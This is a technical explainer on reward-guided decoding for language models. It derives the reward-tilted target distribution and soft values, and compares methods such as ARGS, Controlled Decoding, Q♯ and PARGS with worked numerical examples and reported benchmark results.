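# Guided decoding with reward models for instruction following

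## The models involved and what it means to guide decoding

Guided decoding methods steer a large language model's output during generation, without changing the model's weights. A second model scores candidate words or drafts, and the decoder, the procedure that picks the words, favours those with high scores. Researchers developed the approach around 2020 to keep generated text free of insults or to give it a chosen tone. From 2023 on, they turned to scorers that learn from human preferences. Recent work applies these scorers to instruction following, which means getting a model to do what a user asks, in the way the user specifies.

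### From logits to text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "learning" may be a single token, but more often it splits into "learn" and "-ing", as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain. The vocabulary is the set of all tokens a model can use, about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3. Given a prompt x and the part of the response y that already exists, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The decoder picks a token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

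p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose only three candidates for the next token matter, "want", "prefer" and "need", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, "want". Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so it picks "prefer" about a quarter of the time. To control how random the draw is, the decoder divides all logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "want" to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. Many systems also sample only among the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling). *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a known weakness of greedy decoding. Picking the most probable next token can rule out a better sentence that starts with a less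 likely word.

A model that has only been pretrained to predict the next token on a large amount of text will continue a prompt but may not answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further on instructions and preferences, answers in two sentences and stops. In guided decoding, the base model is the frozen model whose output the scorer steers, and either kind of model can fill this role. Guidance has to get a purely pretrained model to answer at all, but an instruction-tuned model already does, so guidance only has to improve the quality of its answer.

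### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model takes a prompt x and a finished response y and returns one number, r(x, y). It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where an annotator (a person or another language model) has marked one response as better. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. The annotator prefers the response that recommends a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other response suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it.

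To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a positive strength s, and that a judge prefers the first of two responses with probability s₁ / (s₁ + s₂). If each strength is the exponential of a reward, s = exp(r), the probability becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, that means minimising

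loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

When the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so most of the correction during training comes from pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

According to Lambert, a reward model is usually a language model with a small added linear layer that computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, built one this way from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using a dataset with 112,000 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Its scores matched the annotators' preferences on 74.58% of held-out pairs, so on about one pair in four it would steer a decoder toward the response people liked less.

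Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3 is neither good nor bad in itself. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so nothing in the loss makes scores comparable across prompts. The loss also uses only finished responses, so a decoder that scores a partial response relies on the reward model for something it was never trained to do.

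Some authors use the term "reward model" more broadly. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, includes models that write critiques and, in the broadest sense, fixed rules and program compilers. Guided decoding mostly relies on scalar scores because a decoder can add a number to a logit, but not a written critique.

### Combining the two

Guided decoding, then, means generating text from a frozen base model while a reward model or a value model influences which tokens or drafts the decoder keeps. (A value model predicts, from an unfinished response, the reward that the finished one will get.) In its simplest token-by-token form, the one Khanov and colleagues use, the decoder computes for each candidate token v

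score(v) = logit(v) + λ · r(x, y so far, v)

and then either takes the highest score or samples from the softmax of the scores. The number λ is the guidance strength. Say the scorer gives "prefer" a reward of 1 and the other two candidates 0, and λ is 2. The logits 2, 1 and 0 become 2, 3 and 0, and the probability of "prefer" jumps from 24% to 71%. Other methods never touch the logits: they sample several drafts, whole or partial, and keep the one with the best score.

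When the guidance strength λ is zero, the model behaves like the base model. In experiments by Khanov and colleagues, raising λ increased the average reward at first and then lowered it, even though the same reward model both guided decoding and scored the responses. The responses also became less coherent with their prompts.

Researchers measure how far guidance has moved the output with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a base distribution p and a guided distribution q it is

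KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y | x) · log [ q(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It equals zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q puts weight on responses that are improbable under p. For the single step in the example it comes to about 0.47. Divergence accumulates over a response, so twenty tokens in a row with a push of that size would bring the total to about 9.4. That is a lot. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, treat the divergence as a proxy for lost capabilities and for over-fitting to the reward, and they restrict their comparisons to values below 10 because the signs of over-fitting are plain beyond that. Many methods accordingly aim for high reward at low divergence, a goal whose exact solution multiplies each base-model probability by exp(λ × reward) and renormalises.

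### Other ways of steering a model

Prompting changes only the input, for example by adding "reply in formal English", and the decoder runs as before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model during training to change the weights, so the finished model no longer needs the reward model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022. Grammar-constrained decoding methods such as DOMINO block every token that would break a formal grammar, like the syntax of a data format. Activation steering alters the network's internal states as it runs. Inference-Time Intervention, for instance, shifts the activations of a few attention heads in a direction associated with truthful answers.

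The boundary between guided decoding and grammar-constrained decoding is the least settled. In their survey, Wang and colleagues define guided decoding as using any function that adjusts the next-token distribution under some condition, and they include DOMINO, which enforces grammar constraints. Work on reward models uses the term more narrowly, for decoding guided by a learned scorer. Yang and Klein (2021) illustrate in *FUDGE* how the two approaches differ. A hard constraint can guarantee success when a program can detect a violation as soon as it occurs, as with metre and rhyme in a poem. No such test exists for whether a text is formal or on topic, so the best available option is a graded score, which cannot guarantee success.

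These techniques can also be combined. The base model in a guided decoding experiment usually receives a prompt with instructions, and it has often been trained with RLHF before being frozen.

### Two senses of following an instruction

Some instructions set conditions that anyone can check, such as fewer than 200 words, no commas, or three sections, and a response follows them by meeting those conditions. Other prompts make an open request, such as for advice on preparing for a job interview, and a response follows them if the person asking would find it helpful. Checking a 200-word limit doesn't measure helpfulness, since 150 words of nonsense would pass and an excellent 400-word answer would fail.

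Researchers test the two separately, with a program for the conditions and usually a language model as judge for the rest. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) reports both tests for a method that guides models toward obeying the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer sets before a conversation starts. On the judged benchmark, the method came first in all 15 combinations of model and task. On IFEval, where a program checks the conditions, it was only about level with the strongest competing methods. The gap may partly reflect the training pairs, which came from the same family of data as the judged benchmark, but it also fits how reward models learn. A preference pair records which response an annotator liked better overall, so a broken word limit affects the score only to the extent that annotators noticed it and minded. Guidance with such a reward model therefore pushes toward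 general helpfulness, and toward meeting the word limit only by luck or special training.

### From attribute classifiers to preference models

The early methods controlled one fixed attribute at a time. Their main predecessor, the Plug and Play Language Model, was very slow because it adjusted the base model's internal states up to ten times for each token. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) replaced these adjustments with a small language model trained to imitate text both with and without an attribute. Applying Bayes' rule to its two predictions gives the probability that the text has the attribute, for every possible next token at once. In this way, a model with 345 million parameters could guide one with 1.5 billion, more than 30 times as fast as the Plug and Play Language Model.

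Yang and Klein trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have a desired attribute, and multiplied the base model's probabilities by the classifier's output. In their example, the attribute is formality and the choice is between "want" and "prefer". Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small language models, an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text, and added the difference between their logits to the base model's logits. With GPT-3 Ada as the base model, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from about 52% to 11%.

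Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, called their scorer a reward model, but it still rated toxicity or sentiment, and they listed instruction following as future work. Mudgal et al. and Khanov et al. moved to preferences by guiding decoding with Bradley-Terry reward models. This change was decisive for instruction following because a preference model, unlike a toxicity classifier, scores a response relative to its prompt. The same paragraph can therefore earn a high reward after one request and a low one after another.

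### Why people want it, and what it requires

The first advantage of guided decoding is that a team doesn't have to retrain the base model. Khanov and colleagues motivate their method by the cost and instability of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, which a team must run again whenever the reward changes. With guided decoding, the team replaces the scorer instead. It can also adjust the balance during decoding by changing λ or mixing scorers. Mudgal and colleagues combined several rewards without additional training, and Yang and Klein generated couplets by adding the log-probabilities from separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence.

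One scorer can also serve several base models. Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 Large and then LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters with the same small reward model, and the scorer of Mudgal and colleagues also worked with a base model it had not seen in training. But Yang and Klein allow a scorer to be moved only between models that divide text into the same tokens.

However, guided decoding adds computation to every response, because the scorer has to run each time. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that methods that update the weights are efficient at inference but offer little flexibility. Guidance therefore makes the most sense when the desired behaviour differs between users or changes often, or when nobody involved can train the base model. For one fixed behaviour and millions of users, a single training run is probably cheaper.

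Token-level guidance requires access to only some of the base model's logits. Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most probable tokens at each step, and Liu and colleagues used only the 100 log-probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-3 API returned. Without any logits, a decoder needs samples, usually many. Energy-Based Decoding, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, needs only to draw whole responses and regenerate them from some point onward.

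Both methods depend on what the base model already finds probable. A decoder that rescores the top-k candidates can never pick a token outside them, however high its reward. Sampling has a similar but less strict limit. If nearly all drafts from a pretrained model ramble on from the prompt, the highest-scoring one will most likely ramble too.

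## The target distribution: base model probability weighted by reward

The two aims of guided decoding, high reward and low divergence from the base model, fit into one objective. For a given prompt x, the best guided distribution q is the one that maximises

E_q[ r(x, y) ] − (1/λ) · KL( q ‖ p )

Here p is the base model's distribution over whole responses, and E_q is the average over responses sampled from q. A larger λ weakens the penalty for diverging from p, relative to the reward. RLHF with a KL penalty trains on the same objective, so a perfect guided decoder and a perfectly trained RLHF model would produce each response with the same probability.

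### The solution and its proof

The exact solution is the reward-tilted distribution

π*(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( λ · r(x, y) ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ p(y | x) · exp( λ · r(x, y) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves this in a few lines. Take the logarithm of the formula and solve it for the reward, which gives r = (1/λ) · [ log(π*/p) + log Z ]. Put this into the objective and the terms rearrange to

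E_q[ r ] − (1/λ) · KL( q ‖ p ) = (1/λ) · log Z(x) − (1/λ) · KL( q ‖ π* )

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second can only lower the total and is zero only when q = π*, so π* is the only maximizer. A decoder that samples from any other q falls short of the optimum by exactly KL(q ‖ π*)/λ.

Suppose a pretrained model has three possible responses to a request. 90% of the time it continues the prompt instead of answering (reward 0), 9% of the time it gives an adequate answer (reward 1), and 1% of the time it gives an excellent one (reward 3).

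| λ | Rambling | Adequate | Excellent | Average reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 2.92 | 4.35 |

Weighting by reward multiplies the odds between any two responses by exp(λ × difference in reward). Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt therefore has no effect, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry training leaves that constant undetermined. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect as doubling λ, so values of λ are not comparable between reward models. For Energy-Based Decoding, Wang and colleagues address this by standardising the rewards for each prompt, using the mean and standard deviation of a small first batch of responses.

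### The Bayesian reading and the two limits

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the factor exp(λr) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. This view separates the problem of choosing a target distribution from the problem of approximating it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) makes the same point about training, describing RLHF with a KL penalty as one way to approximate the posterior, by minimising the divergence between the trained model and π*. Guided decoding is another way. Two guided decoders may have different targets, or they may have the same target and sample from it with different accuracy.

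The analogy is a little loose, because a likelihood must lie between 0 and 1 and exp(λr) can be far larger. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that dividing exp(λr) by its maximum over all responses would fix this, but that finding the maximum is no easier than the original problem. If the maximum were known, we could sample exactly from π* by drawing responses from the base model and accepting each with probability exp(λr) divided by this maximum.

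As λ goes to 0, every factor goes to 1 and π* becomes the base model. As λ goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and Perez call this distribution collapse and show that maximising reward without the KL term always leads to it. A language model gives nearly every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so in this limit π* produces whichever string the reward model scores highest, even if no person would write it. The collapse is milder when many responses tie for the highest reward, because they keep their relative base probabilities. If the reward is 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing it, the limit is the base model conditioned on passing.

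### From whole responses to next tokens

The target is a distribution over whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. Let s stand for the prompt and the response so far, and v for a candidate next token. To get the target probability of v, add up π* over all responses that begin with s and v, and divide by the total for all responses that begin with s. The base probability of the shared beginning cancels, which leaves

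π*(v | s) = p(v | s) · E_p[ exp(λr) | s, v ] / E_p[ exp(λr) | s ]

The average E_p[ exp(λr) | s, v ] covers all the ways in which the base model might finish the response after s and v. Its logarithm, divided by λ, is the soft value:

V_soft(s) = (1/λ) · log E_p[ exp(λr) | s ]

The exact decoding rule is then to add λ · V_soft(s, v) to the logit of each token v and apply the softmax. This is the token-by-token rule from the previous section, with the soft value in place of the reward model's score for an unfinished text.

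The soft value of a complete response is its reward. The soft value of the prompt alone is (1/λ) · log Z(x), as *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) also derives. When the next-token probabilities along a response are multiplied, the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving the target probability p(y | x) · exp(λr) / Z(x), so the factorisation is exact.

Soft values also obey a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the response:

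V_soft(s) = (1/λ) · log Σ p(v | s) · exp( λ · V_soft(s, v) )

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets this quantity as the highest average reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, that guidance can achieve from s onward.

The soft value also appears under other constraints. In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) replace the KL penalty with a minimum on output diversity and a maximum on how improbable the output may be under the base model. Their optimal decoder multiplies each base probability by an exponentiated potential and then applies a temperature. At a temperature of 1, it is the reward-tilted distribution, and the potential is the soft value.

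The formula requires the decoder to control everything that the reward depends on. Zhang gives a counterexample for systems that use outside tools. If a model has only one possible action and a fair coin then decides between reward 0 and reward 1, the formula with λ = 1 assigns the reward of 1 a probability of 73%, but the decoder can't change the actual probability from 50%. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary text generation, because appending a token has only one possible result.

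### Controlled Decoding and the plain expected reward

Mudgal and colleagues built Controlled Decoding on a simpler quantity, the plain expected reward V(s) = E_p[ r | s ]. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns a single step. After the text s, it looks for the next-token distribution q that maximises

λ · ( E_q[ V(s, v) ] − V(s) ) − KL( q(· | s) ‖ p(· | s) )

The bracketed term is the gain in expected reward when q picks the next token and the base model writes everything after it. The proof above also applies here, with tokens in place of responses and V in place of r, so the unique solution multiplies each p(v | s) by exp( λ · V(s, v) ).

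The theorem is correct, but its objective assumes that guidance stops after one token, whereas the decoder applies the solution at every token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenwise formulation is more restrictive than reinforcement learning on whole sequences. They also note that they evaluate with the KL divergence of whole responses, which favours training methods such as PPO that optimise for it directly.

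The exact rule exponentiates the reward of each possible ending and then averages, while Controlled Decoding averages first and then exponentiates. For example, suppose λ = 1 and the next token is A or B, each with a base probability of 0.5. The reward is always 1 after A, and 0 or 2 with equal probability after B.

The expected reward is 1 for both A and B, so expected-value guidance leaves each with a probability of 0.5. The exact factors are e¹ ≈ 2.72 for A and (e⁰ + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19 for B, so B's probability under the target is 4.19 / (2.72 + 4.19) ≈ 0.61.

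B should get the extra probability because guidance continues after it. At the next step, guidance raises the probability of the ending with reward 2 from 50% to 88%. The average reward after B is then 1.76, and the KL divergence from the base model at that step is 0.33. The difference, 1.43, is the soft value of B. Expected-value guidance scores B as if the base model would finish the response without guidance.

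At λ = 1, expected-value guidance brings the objective to only 0.02 below its maximum of 1.24. The error grows with λ. At λ = 3, the target gives B a probability of 0.91, while expected-value guidance still gives it 0.5. For small λ, the soft value is roughly the expected reward plus λ/2 times the variance of the reward. The two rules therefore nearly agree when guidance is weak, or when the variance of the final reward is about the same for all candidates.

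With strong guidance, expected-value guidance and the exact rule can choose opposite branches. Zhou and colleagues construct a case in which the left branch always earns 0.1, while the right branch earns 1 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on the right is only 0.05, so as λ grows, expected-value guidance increasingly favors the left branch and its average reward approaches 0.1. The exact rule instead goes right and picks the ending worth 1. If the base model is equally likely to take either branch, the average reward under expected-value guidance rises to about 0.47 near λ = 7, then falls back toward 0.1, even with perfect values and a perfect reward model.

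Zhou and colleagues add that expected-value guidance diverges further from the base model than the exact rule does if the left branch is much less likely than the right. Their calculation counts only the divergence at the first choice. Over the whole response, the exact rule diverges by an additional log 20, about 3, because it picks an ending that the base model reaches 5% of the time. The claim then holds only if the left branch is less than a twentieth as likely as the right.

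Later papers often blur the distinction. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the objective for whole responses and presents a tokenwise rule as the closed-form solution, but fits the value model to rewards with a squared error, which yields averages instead of soft values. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the value as the expected reward under the optimal guided decoder and leaves out the KL cost. In the A/B example, that makes B worth 1.76 and gives it a probability of 0.68, which is above the target.

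### Constraints that a response either meets or fails

Many instructions allow no middle ground: a response has three bullet points or it doesn't. Let the reward be 1 for meeting the constraint and 0 for failing it. The expected reward of an unfinished response is then the probability c that the base model will complete it successfully, as *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) spells out for a reward that marks responses as safe or unsafe. Expected-value guidance multiplies a token's base probability by exp(λc). The exact factor is

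E_p[ exp(λr) | s, v ] = 1 + c · (e^λ − 1)

Both factors rise with c, so they rank the candidates in the same order, and the reversal in the example by Zhou and colleagues cannot happen. The factors differ in how much weight they give that ranking relative to the base model's own preferences. For example, the base model might succeed 20% of the time after one token and 2% of the time after another.

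| λ | Advantage of the better token, expected value | Advantage of the better token, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 2.5 times | 7.7 times |
| 20 | 37 times | 10 times |

Expected-value guidance is too weak at moderate λ and too strong at high λ. The exact advantage levels off at 10, the ratio of the two success probabilities, because the target approaches the base model conditioned on success as λ grows. Yang and Klein's rule, which multiplies each base probability by the classifier's output, is this limit. A single pass/fail constraint therefore requires no new kind of value model, only one that predicts c and a decoder that puts c into the right formula.

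Zhang shows that, for whole responses, the odds of success go up by a factor of e^λ. With λ = 3, a base model that meets a constraint 20% of the time would meet it 83% of the time, and one that meets it 1% of the time would reach only 17%. Raising the second model to 90% would take a λ of about 6.8.

When an instruction has several constraints, the pass/fail formula still applies if the reward is 1 only when a response meets all of them. If the reward instead counts the constraints met, the problem from the A/B example returns. Opening A always leads to a response that meets one of two constraints, while opening B is equally likely to lead to one that meets both or neither. Expected-value guidance scores the two openings equally, even though only B can lead to a response that meets both constraints. The same problem occurs when a reward model combines constraints with general helpfulness,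 because the score then has many levels.

### The normaliser and the top-k candidates

Nobody can compute Z(x) exactly for a real model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token responses, and each would need a reward. Some methods, such as the Metropolis-Hastings sampler in Energy-Based Decoding, only compare pairs of complete responses, so Z(x) cancels. Normalizing over the next token requires a sum of only 128,000 terms, which the softmax computes once every token has a value.

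These small sums add up to the right total only if the values are soft values. The sum over next tokens then equals exp( λ · V_soft(s) ), so the intermediate terms cancel. Zhang shows that with plain expected values, the token probabilities multiply to the target only if the accumulated normalisers are the same for every response. In the A/B example they differ: relative to the expected reward, the normaliser is 1 after A and 4.19 / 2.72 ≈ 1.54 after B. Dividing by it at the next step removes exactly the extra weight that responses through B should have had.

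Evaluating all 128,000 tokens in a vocabulary at every step usually takes too much computation, so many decoders evaluate only the top-k candidates. Hu and colleagues state that they do this to avoid evaluating the whole vocabulary. If the decoder discards all other tokens, it in effect replaces the base model in the target distribution with a truncated one. This can exclude most long responses. If the top k tokens hold 98% of the probability at each step, only about 2% of the base model's 200-token responses contain only top-k tokens. Losing many of the others probably does little harm, and ordinary top-k sampling excludes them too. But when an instruction calls for an unusual opening or format, the token needed to satisfy it may be among those discarded.

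Liu, Li and colleagues keep the remaining tokens and multiply their probabilities by exp(λ · V(s)), the factor for the text so far. This treats every unscored token as average. It preserves the full range of possible responses but doesn't distinguish good unscored tokens from bad ones. If the top candidates are better than average, the unscored tokens must also be worse on average than this factor implies.

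### Estimating the soft value

The soft value is harder to estimate than the expected reward because a few very good endings can dominate the average of exp(λr). If λ is large and the base model succeeds after a given text 1% of the time, estimating this average to within about 10% takes roughly 10,000 sampled endings, compared with 100 if it succeeds half the time. The guarantee that Zhou and colleagues prove for their method also weakens as exp(λr) becomes more variable relative to its mean.

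Zhao and colleagues train a network, which they call a twist function, to approximate E_p[ exp(λr) | s ] directly, up to a constant. They then generate several responses in parallel, duplicating the promising ones and dropping others along the way. The final weights use the true reward, so with enough parallel samples the output approaches the target even if the twist function is inaccurate, though sampling is then less efficient. They tested the method on finding undesirable outputs, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling in missing text, but not on instruction following.

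Zhou and colleagues instead train a model to predict the whole distribution of final rewards under the base model. The soft value for any λ can be calculated from that distribution, so λ can change without new training. For pass/fail rewards, the distribution reduces to the single number c. They compared their method, Q♯, with expected-value guidance on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The value model had 1 billion parameters and the Llama base models had 8 billion.

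| Task and base model | Accuracy: base model | Accuracy: expected value | Accuracy: Q♯ | KL: expected value | KL: Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The gains in accuracy are small, between 0.6 and 2.2 points, and may not all come from the formula. The published Q♯ also differs from earlier methods in its loss function and in collecting new training data with the guided model. In ablations on validation problems, each of these choices alone added about one or two points.

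The difference in divergence is much larger, at least a factor of two on both tasks, and the pass/fail formula predicts it. For example, the base model might solve a problem 80% of the time after one token and 60% of the time after another. At λ = 10, the setting Zhou and colleagues chose for Q♯, expected-value guidance favours the first token by a factor of 7.4, while the exact rule favours it by a factor of 1.3. They also found that expected-value guidance was much more sensitive to λ, and that at high settings it solved fewer problems than the unguided base model. The same should hold for checkable instructions such as word limits, which are also either met or not, though these experiments didn't include any.

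## Why a reward for a finished response misjudges an unfinished one

The exact decoding rule needs a soft value for every unfinished text, and estimating one takes extra training or many sampled endings. ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, avoids this by scoring the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model, as if the text were a complete response, and using that score instead.

### ARGS step by step

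At each step, ARGS appends each of the top-k candidate tokens to the text so far, runs the reward model on all k results, and adds λ times the reward to each candidate's logit. Its greedy version keeps the token with the highest total, and its stochastic version samples one.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants advice on job interviews and has already said that any job would do. Ordinary greedy decoding replies "What kind of work would you like to do?", while ARGS begins "Have you tried preparing for the interview?" The two replies part at the first token. With invented numbers and λ = 1.5, that step might look like this:

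| Candidate | Log-probability | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Have | −1.6 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Sure | −2.3 | 0.6 | −1.4 |

Greedy ARGS picks "Have". The stochastic version picks it about half the time, up from 22% without guidance.

The main tests used LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that annotators compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. With λ = 1.5 and k = 10, the average reward rose from 5.73 to 6.87. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding on 64.33% of them and at least as good as top-k sampling on 54.33%, so top-k sampling won outright on 45.67%. On a second dataset, with smaller OPT models, the average reward for ARGS was about the same as for PPO (5.98 against 5.88). These were good results in early 2024 for a method that trains only the reward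 model. However, some of the published samples are odd. Asked about winter gloves, ARGS recommends leather and then writes seven sentences in a row that begin "They are also".

### The objection

In the table above, the reward model gives the one-word reply "Have" a score of 1.1, but no annotator compared fragments like that. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the score at the last token of a finished response, so it does not constrain the scores of prefixes, the unfinished responses that a decoder has to evaluate. Guided decoding needs prefix scores that predict the final reward, but this training does not ensure that they do.

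Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. They write the reward of a response as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training determines only the total. If the total is 2, three tokens may contribute 0, 0 and 2, or 5, −7 and 4, and both splits fit the training data equally well. Guidance has no effect until the last token under the first split, while under the second it favors a first token that scores 5 even though the next token contributes −7.

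The theorem is about what the loss permits, and trained networks may behave better. A reward model processes finished and unfinished text with the same weights, so it could well give sensible scores to prefixes. But if it treats a prefix as a finished response, a sensible score for most prefixes would be low, because they stop in the middle.

Take the instruction "answer in exactly two sentences, the second a question", and suppose the user asks whether to learn Python or R first. The base model has written "Start with Python, because more jobs ask for it." Up to the final question mark, every prefix of a perfect answer breaks the instruction. The following numbers are again invented, with λ = 1.5:

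| Next token | Base model | Reward if the text stopped here | ARGS | Average final reward | Guidance by final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (end of response) | 15% | 1 | 78% | 1 | 2% |
| What | 60% | −1 | 16% | 2.8 | 97% |
| It | 25% | −1 | 6% | 0.5 | 1% |

ARGS now usually stops after one sentence, which is certain to fail. It also doesn't favour "What" over "It", although this token largely decides whether the second sentence will be a question. A penalty for looking unfinished does harm here because it is smaller for the end token, which makes the text look more finished than the other candidates do. If the penalty were equal for all candidates, the softmax would cancel it.

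A word limit causes the opposite problem. A response heading for 300 words satisfies a 200-word limit for its first 200 words. The score can reflect the violation only after that, when it is too late to plan a shorter answer.

Measurements suggest that ordinary prefix scores are often close to noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven standard reward models and tested how often they ranked the preferred response higher. They were right 83.9% to 93.5% of the time on whole responses, but only 48.0% to 60.1% of the time on the first half of each response, where guessing would give 50%. The scores also fluctuated within a response, typically by about 3 points from one token to the next for the model built on Llama 3.1 8B. If two candidates at the same step differed by that much, λ = 1.5 would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by about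 90.

Rashid and colleagues also compared a reward model's choices with those of two annotators, who picked the more promising of two partial summaries. The model agreed with them on 50% of pairs cut at a quarter of their length, 43% at half and 50% at three quarters. On full summaries it agreed on 80%. The experiment used only about ten pairs per length, so it adds little to Nikulkov's.

### Training on prefixes

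The obvious repair is to train the reward model on unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length i and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the prefixes:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺₁…y⁺ᵢ) − r(x, y⁻₁…y⁻ᵢ) )

Each prefix gets the label of the full response it came from. Many of these labels are wrong for the prefix, since the losing response may have started better and gone wrong in its last line, but these errors should average out over many pairs. Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the sigmoid of the difference between two prefixes' scores equals the probability that the first prefix belongs to the winning response.

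However, that result also assumes that preferences between prefixes fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose prefix A always ends with reward 0, C always ends with reward 1, and B ends with −10 or +10 with equal probability. A beats B half the time, and C beats B almost exactly half the time. A and C would therefore need almost the same score, yet C beats A 73% of the time. No network that gives each prefix a single score can reproduce all three probabilities, however flexible it is.

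At decoding time, the method (PARGS) uses the same formula as ARGS with the retrained scores. Rashid and colleagues also work out which distribution this samples from. For each length i, let πᵢ be the reward-tilted distribution over prefixes of that length:

πᵢ(y₁…yᵢ | x) ∝ p(y₁…yᵢ | x) · exp( λ · r(x, y₁…yᵢ) )

This is what RLHF would aim for if every response ended after i tokens. The next-token distribution of PARGS is then

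π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ∝ πᵢ(y₁…yᵢ | x) / πᵢ₋₁(y₁…yᵢ₋₁ | x)

Dividing the new prefix's probability by the old prefix's leaves the base probability of yᵢ times exp(λ × the change in score). The old prefix's score is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the candidates' probabilities are normalized. Unlike in an ordinary conditional probability, the two probabilities in this ratio come from different distributions, so PARGS does not match any single RLHF policy. The mismatch would disappear if the prefix score were the soft value, because every πᵢ would then describe the beginnings of the same full responses. Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch as a trade-off because the exact calculation requires summing over every possible continuation.

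The comparison used summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), HH-RLHF conversations and UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions. A separate reward model, trained on full responses, graded the output on 100 samples per task.

| Average reward | Unguided sampling | ARGS | PARGS | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| HH-RLHF | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
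| UltraFeedback | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

PARGS clearly beats ARGS on summaries. On UltraFeedback the difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and on HH-RLHF it could easily be chance (p = 0.46). In an English-to-German translation test, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, and greedy PARGS raised it to 33.2. However, the reported uncertainties of about 3.5 points are larger than either change.

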